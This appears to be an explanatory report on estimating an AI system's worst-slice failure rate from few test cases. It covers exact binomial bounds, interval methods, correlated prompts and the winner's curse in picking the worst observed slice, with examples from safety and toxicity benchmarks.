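# Estimating an AI system's worst-slice behavior from very few examples

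## What does "the worst slice" mean, and which number is being estimated?

Worst-slice evaluation tests an AI system to find the part of its work in which it fails most often. Evaluators divide their test cases into slices, which are subsets of cases with a shared property, such as one language, one user group or one kind of request. They compute a result for each slice and ask how bad the worst one is. Two thousand test cases are plenty for estimating an average, but a hundred equal slices would have only twenty cases each, so few that a slice can look terrible or spotless by luck.

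A test case consists of one input to the system, usually a prompt, and a rule for judging the output. A grader, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, applies the rule. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), for example, a language model sorts every answer into refusal, safe compliance (the answer is benign, or corrects a harmful premise) or unsafe compliance. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave their grader a separate checklist for each prompt in the DiagSafe benchmark. A response counts as unsafe if it triggers at least one harmful item and no exemption applies. The grader agreed with human annotators on 95.34% of 236 responses when it used the checklists, compared with 87.29% when it used one generic instruction for all prompts.

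The failure rate of a slice is the true probability that a test drawn from it produces the harmful behavior. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) defines the counterpart for accuracy as the value that a slice's average would approach with unlimited data. Testers can't observe the failure rate directly, so they estimate it from limited data. The simplest estimate is the share of tests that failed.

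Estimates go wrong in two ways. Bias is the amount by which an estimate misses the truth on average, over many imagined repetitions of the test. Variance measures how far it scatters from one repetition to the next. The average squared error is the sum of both:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

If the tester picks a slice before seeing any results, the observed share of failures is an unbiased estimate of that slice's failure rate, so all of its error is variance. With failure rate $p$ and $n$ independent tests, the variance is $p(1-p)/n$. At a failure rate of 2% and twenty tests, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 3.1 percentage points, which is larger than the failure rate.

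### Why evaluators look at slices

A system can perform well on average and still serve one group of people poorly. The standard example is CivilComments, a collection of about 450,000 online comments labeled for toxicity and for the demographic identities each comment mentions. Toxicity classifiers tend to falsely associate mentions of a group with toxicity. To expose this, the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) pairs each of eight identities with each of two labels, toxic and non-toxic, and scores a classifier by its accuracy on the worst of the sixteen resulting groups. When *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) compared several training methods on this test, ordinary training, which optimizes average performance, had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy.

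Language models have the same problem. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested Gemma 3 12B as a toxicity detector on 200 comments for each combination of identity and label. It was least accurate on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, at 53.0%, which means it wrongly flagged nearly half of them.

Which slice comes out worst depends on how the tester divides the data. Marchenko and Somov also averaged the model's accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments within each identity. By that measure, the same predictions scored lowest on comments that mention white people, at 66.5%, slightly below comments that mention Black people, at 67.7%. A slice's failure rate also depends on how tests are drawn from it. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), one model wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for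 any other group. But eight of the thirteen errors were slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, which the benchmark tests only for some groups.

In safety testing, the slices are more often kinds of request. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests in fourteen categories to sixteen language models (some of them the same model with and without extended reasoning). The models complied, fully or in part, 21% of the time, but compliance ranged from about 5% for violent crimes to about 53% for specialized advice. The core of the request set has only ten prompts per category, so for any single model, one prompt can change a category's compliance rate by ten percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6's two worst categories were indiscriminate weapons, at 50% compliance, and specialized advice, at 40%, a difference of about one prompt.

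The worst category could also change with the grader, because compliance is not quite the same as harm. A grader with a class for safe compliance might well have put some of the specialized advice there.

### The sign convention and a running example

Much of the literature measures success, so its worst slice is the one with the lowest score. For example, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) defines worst-group accuracy on CivilComments as the lowest accuracy over sixteen slices, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. This report uses failure rates instead, so the worst slice is always the one with the highest rate. An accuracy of 53% is a failure rate of 47%, and underestimating the lowest accuracy means overestimating the highest failure rate.

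Now take a system with 100 slices and 20 tests in each. Every test is a fresh prompt with one output. The results are these:

| Failures in 20 tests | Share of failures | Number of slices | Failures in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 67 | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 15% | 1 | 3 |
| All | 2% | 100 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, but the slice size is realistic. DiagSafe, from Li and colleagues, has 1,088 attack prompts and 2,401 ordinary prompts across 84 harm labels, an average of about 13 attack prompts and 29 ordinary prompts per label.

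The slice with three failures is the observed worst slice, the one with the highest share of failures in the test data. Its "worst-case failure rate" of 15% could refer to at least three different quantities, and may be a poor estimate of each.

### Three targets

One candidate is the true failure rate of the observed worst slice. A tester might want this number to decide whether the slice needs repair. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), a video-moderation audit, the language group with the highest false-alarm rate was the one whose language was unknown, with 2 errors among 12 harmless items. The 95% interval for its rate runs from 5% to 45%, which includes the English rate of about 9% (4 errors among 46 items).

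Another candidate is the failure rate of the true worst slice, the one that actually fails most often among those tested, even if another slice looked worse in the data. A promise such as "no language we tested fails more than 5% of the time" is about this number. It is at least as high as the true failure rate of the observed worst slice, since that slice is one of the hundred, and it can be much higher.

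Or the sentence may refer to slices and prompts that nobody has tested. Users write in languages the evaluators left out and phrase requests in ways no one anticipated. The people a system serves worst are also hard to identify beforehand, because they often share a combination of several attributes. For this reason, *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers every subpopulation above a chosen size.

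These can be three different numbers even when the data stay exactly as in the table. Suppose the slices are topics, and the one with three failures is tax fraud. Its true failure rate is 2%, and it had an unlucky draw. Forged prescriptions, a topic with no failures in the test, has a true rate of 8%. The other 98 topics are all at 2%. Voice-cloning scams were not among the hundred topics, and there the system fails 30% of the time. Then:

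| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of failures in the observed worst slice | 15% |
| Failure rate of the observed worst slice (tax fraud) | 2% |
| Failure rate of the true worst slice (forged prescriptions) | 8% |
| Worst rate among untested slices (voice cloning) | 30% |

This scenario is plausible. It would produce about 41 failures in 2,000 tests on average, and the example has 40. A slice with a failure rate of 8% would show no failures in twenty tests about 19% of the time. Three failures in twenty tests are unlikely for any one slice with a true rate of 2%, but much more likely to turn up somewhere among a hundred slices. A result picked for being the most extreme tends to exaggerate the true value (the winner's curse).

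More testing helps estimate some of these quantities much more than others. Five hundred new tests on tax fraud would give a fairly good estimate of that topic's failure rate but reveal nothing about forged prescriptions. Finding the true worst slice requires evidence about all hundred topics. For voice cloning, no amount of further testing on the original hundred is enough without an assumption that connects them to the missing topic.

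Tracking one slice can give a different result from tracking the maximum. Marchenko and Somov also ran their toxicity detector in six languages and let an automatic search rewrite its instructions. They scored each language by averaging its rates of missed toxic comments and false alarms. Amharic started out worst, at 27.9%, and fell to 21.8% under one of the rewritten prompts, a gain of 6.1 points. German rose from 22.3% to 25.5%, possibly by chance, and became the worst language. The highest error rate therefore fell by only 2.4 points. A reader who wants to know whether Amharic speakers are better off needs the 6.1-point figure.

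The observed worst slice is more likely to be the true worst when the slices' scores are far apart relative to the noise. Marchenko and Somov randomly resampled their test sets from the original examples thousands of times. For the typical prompt, the worst language stayed the worst in 93% of the resamples. Among the eight identity groups of CivilComments, whose scores are closer together relative to the noise, the worst group stayed the worst in 47%.

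### Two sources of chance

A test result depends partly on which twenty prompts the tester happened to draw from the slice. It also depends on chance in the model's output, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A prompt's query risk, also called its elicitation probability, is the probability that a single sampled response to it shows the harmful behavior. A slice's failure rate is the average query risk of its prompts.

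A single prompt can therefore be far worse than its slice. If tax fraud prompts work 2% of the time on average, one rare phrasing could still work 90% of the time. So asking about the worst untested prompt gives a different answer from asking about the worst untested slice.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Write $q$ for the query risk of a randomly drawn prompt and $p$ for its average, the slice's failure rate. For one output from one prompt,

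$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ comes from differences between prompts, and $\mathrm{E}[q(1-q)]$ from randomness in the outputs for a given prompt. If the tester draws $n$ prompts and samples $k$ outputs from each, the share of failures has variance

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[q(1-q)]}{nk}$$

Raising $k$ shrinks only the output term. Only new prompts shrink the other one.

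Two slices can have the same 5% failure rate but differ in how failures are spread across prompts. In a uniform slice, every prompt has a query risk of 5%. In a patchy slice, one prompt in twenty always fails and the rest never do. A test with twenty prompts and one output each can't distinguish them, because the number of failures follows the same distribution in both, and the estimated failure rate has a standard deviation of 4.9 points. If the tester instead samples a hundred outputs per prompt, the standard deviation drops to about 0.5 points in the uniform slice but stays at 4.9 in the patchy one, where every output from a given prompt has the same result and repeats add no information. In the patchy slice, there is also a 36% chance that the tester draws none of the failing prompts and sees no failures in all 2,000 outputs.

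Real tests differ in this way too. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, results were fairly consistent for each question but varied a lot between questions. When the models judged whether logical statements were valid, their results were less consistent for each question and varied less between questions.

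Wang found that output noise typically exceeds question noise when evaluators compare two models on the same questions. On the mathematics test MATH500, question noise was typically less than half as large as output noise. This may not hold for a worst-slice failure rate. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the question noise cancels in the difference between them, but it doesn't cancel when evaluators measure a single system's failure rate.

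Whether differences between prompts count toward the error depends on what is being estimated. NIST separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. For the fixed questions, only output noise matters. Accuracy on fixed questions is sometimes the right target, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. A slice's failure rate belongs to the wider universe, so output noise and differences between prompts both count. If a tester samples twenty prompts a hundred times each and treats the outputs as 2,000 independent tests, they will understate the standard deviation of the estimate by a factor of ten in a patchy slice.

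## What can twenty tests say about a single slice?

Suppose a tester chooses one slice, forged prescriptions, before seeing any results. The tester draws twenty prompts at random from it, samples one output for each, and sees no failures. That rules out very high failure rates, but not moderate ones.

If each test fails independently with probability $p$, the number of failures in $n$ tests follows the binomial distribution:

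$$P(k \text{ failures}) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

For zero failures this is just $(1-p)^n$, which gives the chance of missing a problem altogether:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 20 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 3% | 54% | 99 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Twenty tests will usually catch a slice that fails 10% of the time, but slightly more often than not they will miss one that fails 3% of the time. Much larger test sets have the same problem at lower failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model with a 0.1% failure rate would show no failures 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

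### The exact upper bound

The same formula can be turned around to ask which failure rates are still plausible after a given result. The Clopper-Pearson method, which two statisticians published in 1934, sets the upper bound $u$ at the rate where a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance. After $x$ failures in $n$ tests, $u$ solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} u^k (1-u)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

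Suppose the true failure rate is $p$. The bound falls below $p$ only if the tester sees so few failures that, at rate $p$, the chance of seeing that many or fewer is less than 5%. The total chance of getting any such count is therefore also less than 5%, so the bound is at or above $p$ at least 95% of the time, whatever $p$ is.

With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains, and the equation has a simple solution:

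$$(1-u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three approximates the 95% upper bound on the failure rate as 3/n after n tests with no failures. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For twenty tests with no failures, the rule gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%. The exact bound rises to 21.6% with one failure, 28.3% with two and 34.4% with three.

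With no failures in 2,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15%. If those tests were spread evenly over a hundred slices, the bound applies to the average failure rate across slices. That average could be 0.15% even if one slice failed 15% of the time and the other ninety-nine never failed. The 13.9% bound applies to one slice that the tester named in advance, and a bound that covers all hundred slices at once would have to be higher.

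Medicine has used this arithmetic for decades. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, used it to plan small drug trials. Up to 31% of patients on one dose of the cancer drug cisplatin were expected to lose some hearing permanently. If none of seven patients given an added protective treatment lost hearing, doctors could conclude with 90% confidence that the rate under that treatment was below 31%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the rule of three to subgroups (slices) defined by age and gender.

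No method can get a tighter bound out of twenty clean tests without further assumptions. Suppose a method reported an upper bound of 10% after every clean run of twenty. A slice with a true failure rate of 11% would produce a clean run 9.7% of the time, and the bound would be wrong each time, which is more than the 5% allowed. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a paper on learning under safety limits, uses a similar argument to show that a valid bound needs a positive margin even when every observation is identical.

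The slice's true failure rate could be zero, which is always the lower bound after a clean run, so these results don't mean that it probably fails 13.9% of the time. Kaur measures the evidence by how far a result shifts the odds between two candidate rates. Twenty clean tests cut the odds that a slice fails 10% rather than 5% of the time to about a third of what they were. They cut the odds of 2% rather than 1% by a factor of only 1.2, while exactly one failure in twenty would raise those odds by a factor of 1.6. So when failures are rare, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run. For twenty tests and two candidate rates, one half the other, Kaur's formula makes the two results equally informative when the higher rate is about 3.5%.

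### Why the usual error bar fails

Most published error bars come from a different calculation. The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent results follows roughly a bell curve, which gives the familiar 95% interval

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share of failures. If there were no failures, $\hat p$ is zero, so the square root is zero too, and the interval shrinks to a single point. Taken literally, twenty clean tests would prove that the slice never fails. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing samples from the observed results, has the same defect, because redrawing from twenty passes can only produce twenty passes.

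Four methods give the following two-sided 95% intervals for the four kinds of slice in the running example. These intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for a clean slice is 16.8% here, rather than the one-sided 95% limit of 13.9%.

| Failures in 20 | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
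| 1 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 2 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 3.0% to 30.4% |
| 3 | −0.6% to 30.6% | 5.2% to 36.0% | 3.2% to 37.9% | 5.4% to 36.3% |

The normal approximation gives an impossible interval for all hundred slices. Sixty-seven of the intervals have zero width, and the other thirty-three include negative failure rates.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the truth. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the smaller datasets did worse. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size.

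The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over success rates from 0 to 1. The shortfall can be much larger near 0 or 1, where most safety tests fall. If a slice truly fails 2% of the time, the normal interval contains 2% in about 87% of repetitions with 100 tests. With twenty tests, that drops to 33%, because about two times out of three the tester sees no failures and the interval has zero width.

The Wilson interval repairs the formula by computing the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed share. It keeps every rate $p$ for which $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. Bowyer and colleagues prefer it to Clopper-Pearson, which they consider too wide in practice. But Wilson's coverage is only approximate. Its one-sided 95% bound after twenty clean tests is 11.9%, yet a slice that fails 12.5% of the time would pass all twenty tests 6.9% of the time, more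 than the 5% error rate the bound is meant to allow. That inaccuracy is acceptable for describing results, since the interval is narrower. If a safety claim rests on the upper bound, Clopper-Pearson's guaranteed coverage seems worth a bound two percentage points higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individuals by name, sensibly uses Wilson intervals for ordinary proportions and Clopper-Pearson bounds for zero counts.

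Bowyer and colleagues' other recommendation is Bayesian. The tester states a prior, a distribution that describes which failure rates seemed plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 100% starts out equally plausible, and after $x$ failures in $n$ tests the updated distribution is a beta distribution:

$$p \mid x \sim \text{Beta}(1+x,\; 1+n-x)$$

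With a uniform prior, twenty clean tests give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 13.3%, close to the exact 95% confidence bound of 13.9%. A different prior can change this limit a lot. A Beta(1, 49) prior, which has a mean failure rate of 2%, lowers it to 4.2%. Using that prior instead of the uniform one has the same effect as adding 48 clean tests that were never run.

Sometimes the extra tests were actually run, on an older version of the system. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) suggests using an older version's results as the prior for a newer one. If the older version passed twenty tests on forged prescriptions and each counts in full, the limit for the new version is about 7%. But a new version can get worse on just one slice, and the old results then make the decline harder to detect. Readers can judge this risk only if the evaluator states the prior.

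### When prompts resemble each other

So far every test has counted as separate evidence. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which estimates each prompt's query risk from repeated outputs, also treats prompts as independent and describes this as a practical starting point. In many test sets, though, the prompts are related. Evaluators often write one template and vary the details, such as the drug or the doctor's name on a forged prescription, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next.

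Suppose the prompts come in groups of $m$, and let $r$ be the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same group. At $r = 0$ they are unrelated, and at $r = 1$ they always succeed or fail together. Each prompt is then correlated with $m-1$ others, and the variance of the observed share grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

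The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent tests that would give the same precision. If twenty prompts come from four templates, with five prompts per template and a within-template correlation of $r = 0.5$, the design effect is 3 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $20/3$, or about 6.7. Using 6.7 instead of 20 in the zero-failure formula raises the upper bound from 13.9% to about 36%.

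Kaur warns that this last step is only a rule of thumb, because the design effect describes variance and not the chance of a clean run. A beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution, is more careful. For this example it gives a bound of about 29%. The two methods agree on a bound of 53% when $r = 1$, because the tester has then in effect run only four tests.

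In practice, $r$ varies widely. The last column below shows the result of applying each published correlation to twenty prompts in four groups of five.

| Source of the estimate | What the grouped results share | Correlation | Twenty prompts are worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagnosticIQ | one maintenance rule | 0.90 | 4 |
| Qiu, GSM-Symbolic | one math template | 0.74 | 5 |
| Who Gets Named | one prompt, answered repeatedly | 0.26 | 10 |
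| Qiu, SWE-bench Verified | one code repository | 0.04 | 17 |

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions per rule. Correcting for the correlation between questions from the same rule widened the margin of error for a typical model from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the effect of drawing many problems from the same template on a small math model's score. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

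Twenty passes in a slice give no estimate of its $r$, because identical results contain no variation to split between and within templates. Qiu instead estimated $r$ from a pilot on other questions, and widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests. For the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems were nearly as good for planning as results from ten. Qiu cautions that $r$ is specific to a particular model and benchmark, so a value borrowed from another model is a guess. None of the correlations in the table measures harmful behavior.

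Adding more variants of the same templates soon stops helping. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective sample size from repeated ratings of one item can never exceed $1/r$. The same limit applies to variants of a template. With $r = 0.5$, a template is worth at most two independent tests, and four templates at most eight, however many variants the tester writes.

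Repeated outputs from one prompt raise the same problem, and reports don't always give enough detail to correct for it. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what a user would experience.

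Often nobody has recorded which prompts share a template. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, try to infer the groups from the text. They turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and cluster the prompts by similarity. Their Bayesian model estimates both the number of clusters and each cluster's success rate. They tested it on four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts from the security scanner Garak, sampling 25 outputs per prompt from two small language models. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent tests by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. As a rough correction, those factors would raise the zero-failure bound for twenty tests from 13.9% to between 18% and 57%.

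The clustered model's average prediction errors on held-out prompts were also 4% to 73% smaller. Some estimated rates changed too, because the model weights each cluster equally, however many prompts it contains. For one set of attacks on Mamba-2.8B, the estimated success rate fell from 31% to 26%. Whether 26% is the better estimate depends on what the slice is supposed to represent. If real users mostly send the kind of request that fills the largest cluster, equal weights give that cluster too little weight.

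For those attacks on Mamba-2.8B, the clustered model's interval ran from 24% to 28%, while the ordinary one ran from 22% to 40%. Counting fewer independent tests would normally widen an interval, but the clustered one is narrower because the model averages only over the clusters in the test set. Its interval therefore leaves out the chance that a new sample from the slice would contain different kinds of request.

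## Why is the worst observed result usually too high, and often too low?

The bounds for a single slice assume that the tester picked it before seeing any results. In a worst-slice evaluation, the tester measures all hundred slices and then reports the result for the one that came out worst. The reported figure is too high on average because of the winner's curse.

The proof takes two lines. Let $p_k$ be the failure rate of slice $k$ and $\hat p_k$ its observed share of failures, which is unbiased, so $\mathrm{E}[\hat p_k] = p_k$. Then

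$$\max_j \hat p_j \;\ge\; \hat p_k \quad \text{for every slice } k$$

$$\mathrm{E}\big[\max_j \hat p_j\big] \;\ge\; \max_k p_k$$

The second line averages both sides of the first over many repetitions of the test and takes $k$ to be the true worst slice. It is a case of Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function and the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The slices don't have to be independent or equally large. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) gives essentially the same proof for learning programs that pick the action with the highest estimated reward. Van Hasselt (2013) shows in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the bias disappears only if the true worst slice always comes out worst or tied for worst.

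### How large the exaggeration is

Suppose every slice in the running example truly fails 2% of the time. Any given slice then has only a 0.7% chance of three or more failures in twenty tests. The chance that at least one of the hundred slices gets there is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00707)^{100} \approx 51\%$$

The observed worst slice has two failures in 49% of repetitions, three in 45%, and four or more in 6%. Its observed failure rate averages 12.8%, more than six times the true rate, which is the same for every slice.

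The results in the running example are almost exactly what such a system would produce:

| Failures in 20 tests | Slices expected if all fail 2% of the time | Slices in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8 | 67 |
| 1 | 27.2 | 27 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 3 or more | 0.7 | 1 |

So the data give no evidence that the slices differ, but they don't show that the slices are equal either. In the scenario from the first section, forged prescriptions fail 8% of the time and the other 99 topics fail 2% of the time. The worst observed failure rate would average 13.8%, only one percentage point more than if every topic failed 2% of the time. Forged prescriptions would have the highest observed failure rate, alone or tied, in 34% of repetitions.

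A tester who distrusts the 13.8% might run fresh tests on the observed worst slice, which would give an unbiased estimate of that slice's own failure rate. But that slice is usually an ordinary one, so the fresh failure rate would average only 3.2% (if the tester breaks ties at random). The true worst rate is 8%, so the original result is too high and the fresh result is too low.

Van Hasselt proves in general that if a tester chooses the slice with one part of the data and measures it on another, the result on average never exceeds the true maximum, and it falls short whenever the tester has some chance of choosing a slice that isn't the true worst. He illustrates both biases with an earlier experiment on tuning a classifier, which selected for the lowest error, so the directions are reversed. The actual error was 50%, but the best result among the settings tried was 41.7%, and a method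 that kept selection and measurement separate gave 54.2%. For most common kinds of distribution, no estimator of the maximum is unbiased in every case.

How far the observed worst slice falls back on retesting depends on how much of the spread between slices is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this for AI systems that try several changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best. If true values and noise both vary normally, then for the selected candidate

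$$\text{expected true lead over the average} = h^2 \times \text{observed lead over the average}$$

where $h^2$ is the share of the variance in measured results that comes from real differences. With $h^2 = 0.25$, a slice that measured 15% when the average was 2% would have an expected failure rate of about 5%. Shrinkage methods apply this correction to every slice, at the risk of understating one that is truly bad.

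### More slices, smaller slices

Suppose $K$ slices have the same true failure rate, and each result carries independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$. For large $K$, the observed worst exceeds the true rate on average by about

$$s\sqrt{2 \log K}$$

with the natural logarithm. This grows slowly: going from 100 slices to 10,000 multiplies it by only 1.4. It is also too high for the numbers of slices in most evaluations. At $K = 100$ it gives $3.03s$, while the exact value is $2.51s$. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks, gives the next term of the approximation, which brings it down to $2.56s$. The paper also shows that $s\sqrt{2\log K}$ is still an upper limit when the noise is correlated between slices.

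For rare failures, though, the normal formula can be far too low. In the running example $s$ is 3.1 percentage points, so the exact normal value predicts an observed worst of 9.9%, and even the upper limit gives only 11.5%. The correct average is 12.8%. With a true rate of 2%, a slice's observed share can't fall more than two points below the truth, but it can land far above it, and the normal distribution has no such long upper tail. It is safer to calculate directly from the binomial distribution, as in this table, where every slice truly fails 2% of the time:

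| Slices | Tests per slice | Total tests | Average observed worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 7.6% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 17.5% |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 3.6% |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 36.3% |

The last two rows are for the same system and the same budget, but a reader who compared their worst-slice figures would think that one system was ten times as dangerous as the other.

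Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Stylized Meta-Album*, an image benchmark that crosses subjects with artistic styles and can have up to 400 groups per dataset. They suggest averaging the three worst groups. When they used this average instead of the single worst group to choose between versions of a classifier, with 64 groups, the chosen versions had better worst-group accuracy on five of six datasets. The average is steadier, but it still comes from groups selected for having the worst observed results. In the running example, the three worst slices average 11.7%, nearly six times the overall failure rate.

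When slices differ in size, the smallest ones tend to appear at both ends of a ranking. The standard deviation of an observed failure rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tests, so results from small slices vary more. Suppose again that every slice fails 2% of the time. A slice with five tests has no failures 90% of the time, and otherwise has an observed failure rate of at least 20%. A slice with 200 tests has an observed rate between 0.5% and 5% about 98% of the time. In a ranking of both kinds, slices with five tests take nearly all the best and worst places.

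*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) collects cases of this mistake. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural, and so are those with the highest. Someone who looked only at the lowest rates might conclude that country life is healthy. In a county of 100 people, a single death can move the rate from the lowest category to among the highest. Among 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania, the 50 smallest (3%) included six of the 50 top-scoring schools, four times as many as expected, but also nine of the 50 lowest-scoring. Advocates of small schools had cited patterns like the first, but fifth-grade scores showed no overall relation to school size.

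Safety evaluators can make the same mistake, because they often have the least data on rare languages and unusual requests. In the video-moderation audit described earlier, the group with the highest false-alarm rate had only twelve harmless items.

### When the worst result is too low

Now suppose that one slice fails 3% of the time and the other ninety-nine never fail. The observed worst is then always that slice's failure rate in the tests, so it averages 3% and has no bias. Yet the slice passes all twenty tests 54% of the time, so the observed worst is zero in those evaluations and at least 5% in the rest.

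The observed worst can even be too high on average and too low in most repetitions. Suppose three slices fail 1% of the time and the rest never do. The observed worst averages 2.5%, two and a half times the true maximum. But all three slices pass all their tests 55% of the time:

$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$$

If an evaluator repeated this test many times, the average result would overestimate the worst failure rate. But evaluators usually run it only once, and a single run will probably show no failures. So although the raw maximum is biased upward, it isn't a conservative estimate and can't serve as an upper bound.

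Whether the worst observed result is more likely to be too high or too low depends mainly on how many failures we expect in the test. A system that fails 2% of the time everywhere produces about 40 failures in 2,000 tests, and some slice will almost certainly get two or more by chance. If failures occur in only a few slices, and rarely even there, the whole test may produce none.

### Gains in the worst group

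The same errors affect claims that a system's worst group has improved. Marchenko and Somov studied them in prompt optimization, where a program rewrites a model's instructions many times and keeps the highest-scoring version. A reported worst-group gain then involves two selections, the best of many prompts and the worst of several groups. They used CivilComments and their six-language toxicity test, as well as MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, using text from ten genres.

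They calculated how large a gain chance alone would produce. They redrew the test examples 4,000 times, using the same draw for every prompt, and subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt was truly better than the original. Then they recorded the largest remaining gain in each draw. The table gives gains as reductions in the worst group's error rate, averaged over the two kinds of error.

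| Benchmark | Prompts compared | Best observed gain | Average best gain by chance | Draws in which chance did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 74% |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 points | 1.4 points | 1.4% |
| Multilingual toxicity | 20 | 3.4 points | 1.9 points | 13% |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 useless prompts would gain on average. Only the MultiNLI result is clearly better than chance.

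Chance gains were especially large on CivilComments because its worst group often changes when the test set is redrawn. Marchenko and Somov estimate that taking the worst of the eight groups overstated the highest error rate by 1.3 points for the typical prompt. On the other two benchmarks, where one group usually stood out as the worst, the overstatement was about 0.1 points. When a difference between prompts in worst-group accuracy was distinguishable from zero on one half of the CivilComments test set, it held up on the other half only 60% of the time, compared with 89% for differences in the average over groups.

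One experiment isolated the effect of slicing by changing only how roughly 5,000 MultiNLI examples were grouped, while keeping the examples and all the model's answers fixed. Without groups, 17 of 22 optimized prompts were significantly better than the original. The examples were then divided at random into ten groups, so none of the groups was a real weak spot, yet the median number of significant gains in the worst group was zero. The average size of the differences between prompts had not changed, but the error margins had widened roughly with the square root of the number of groups.

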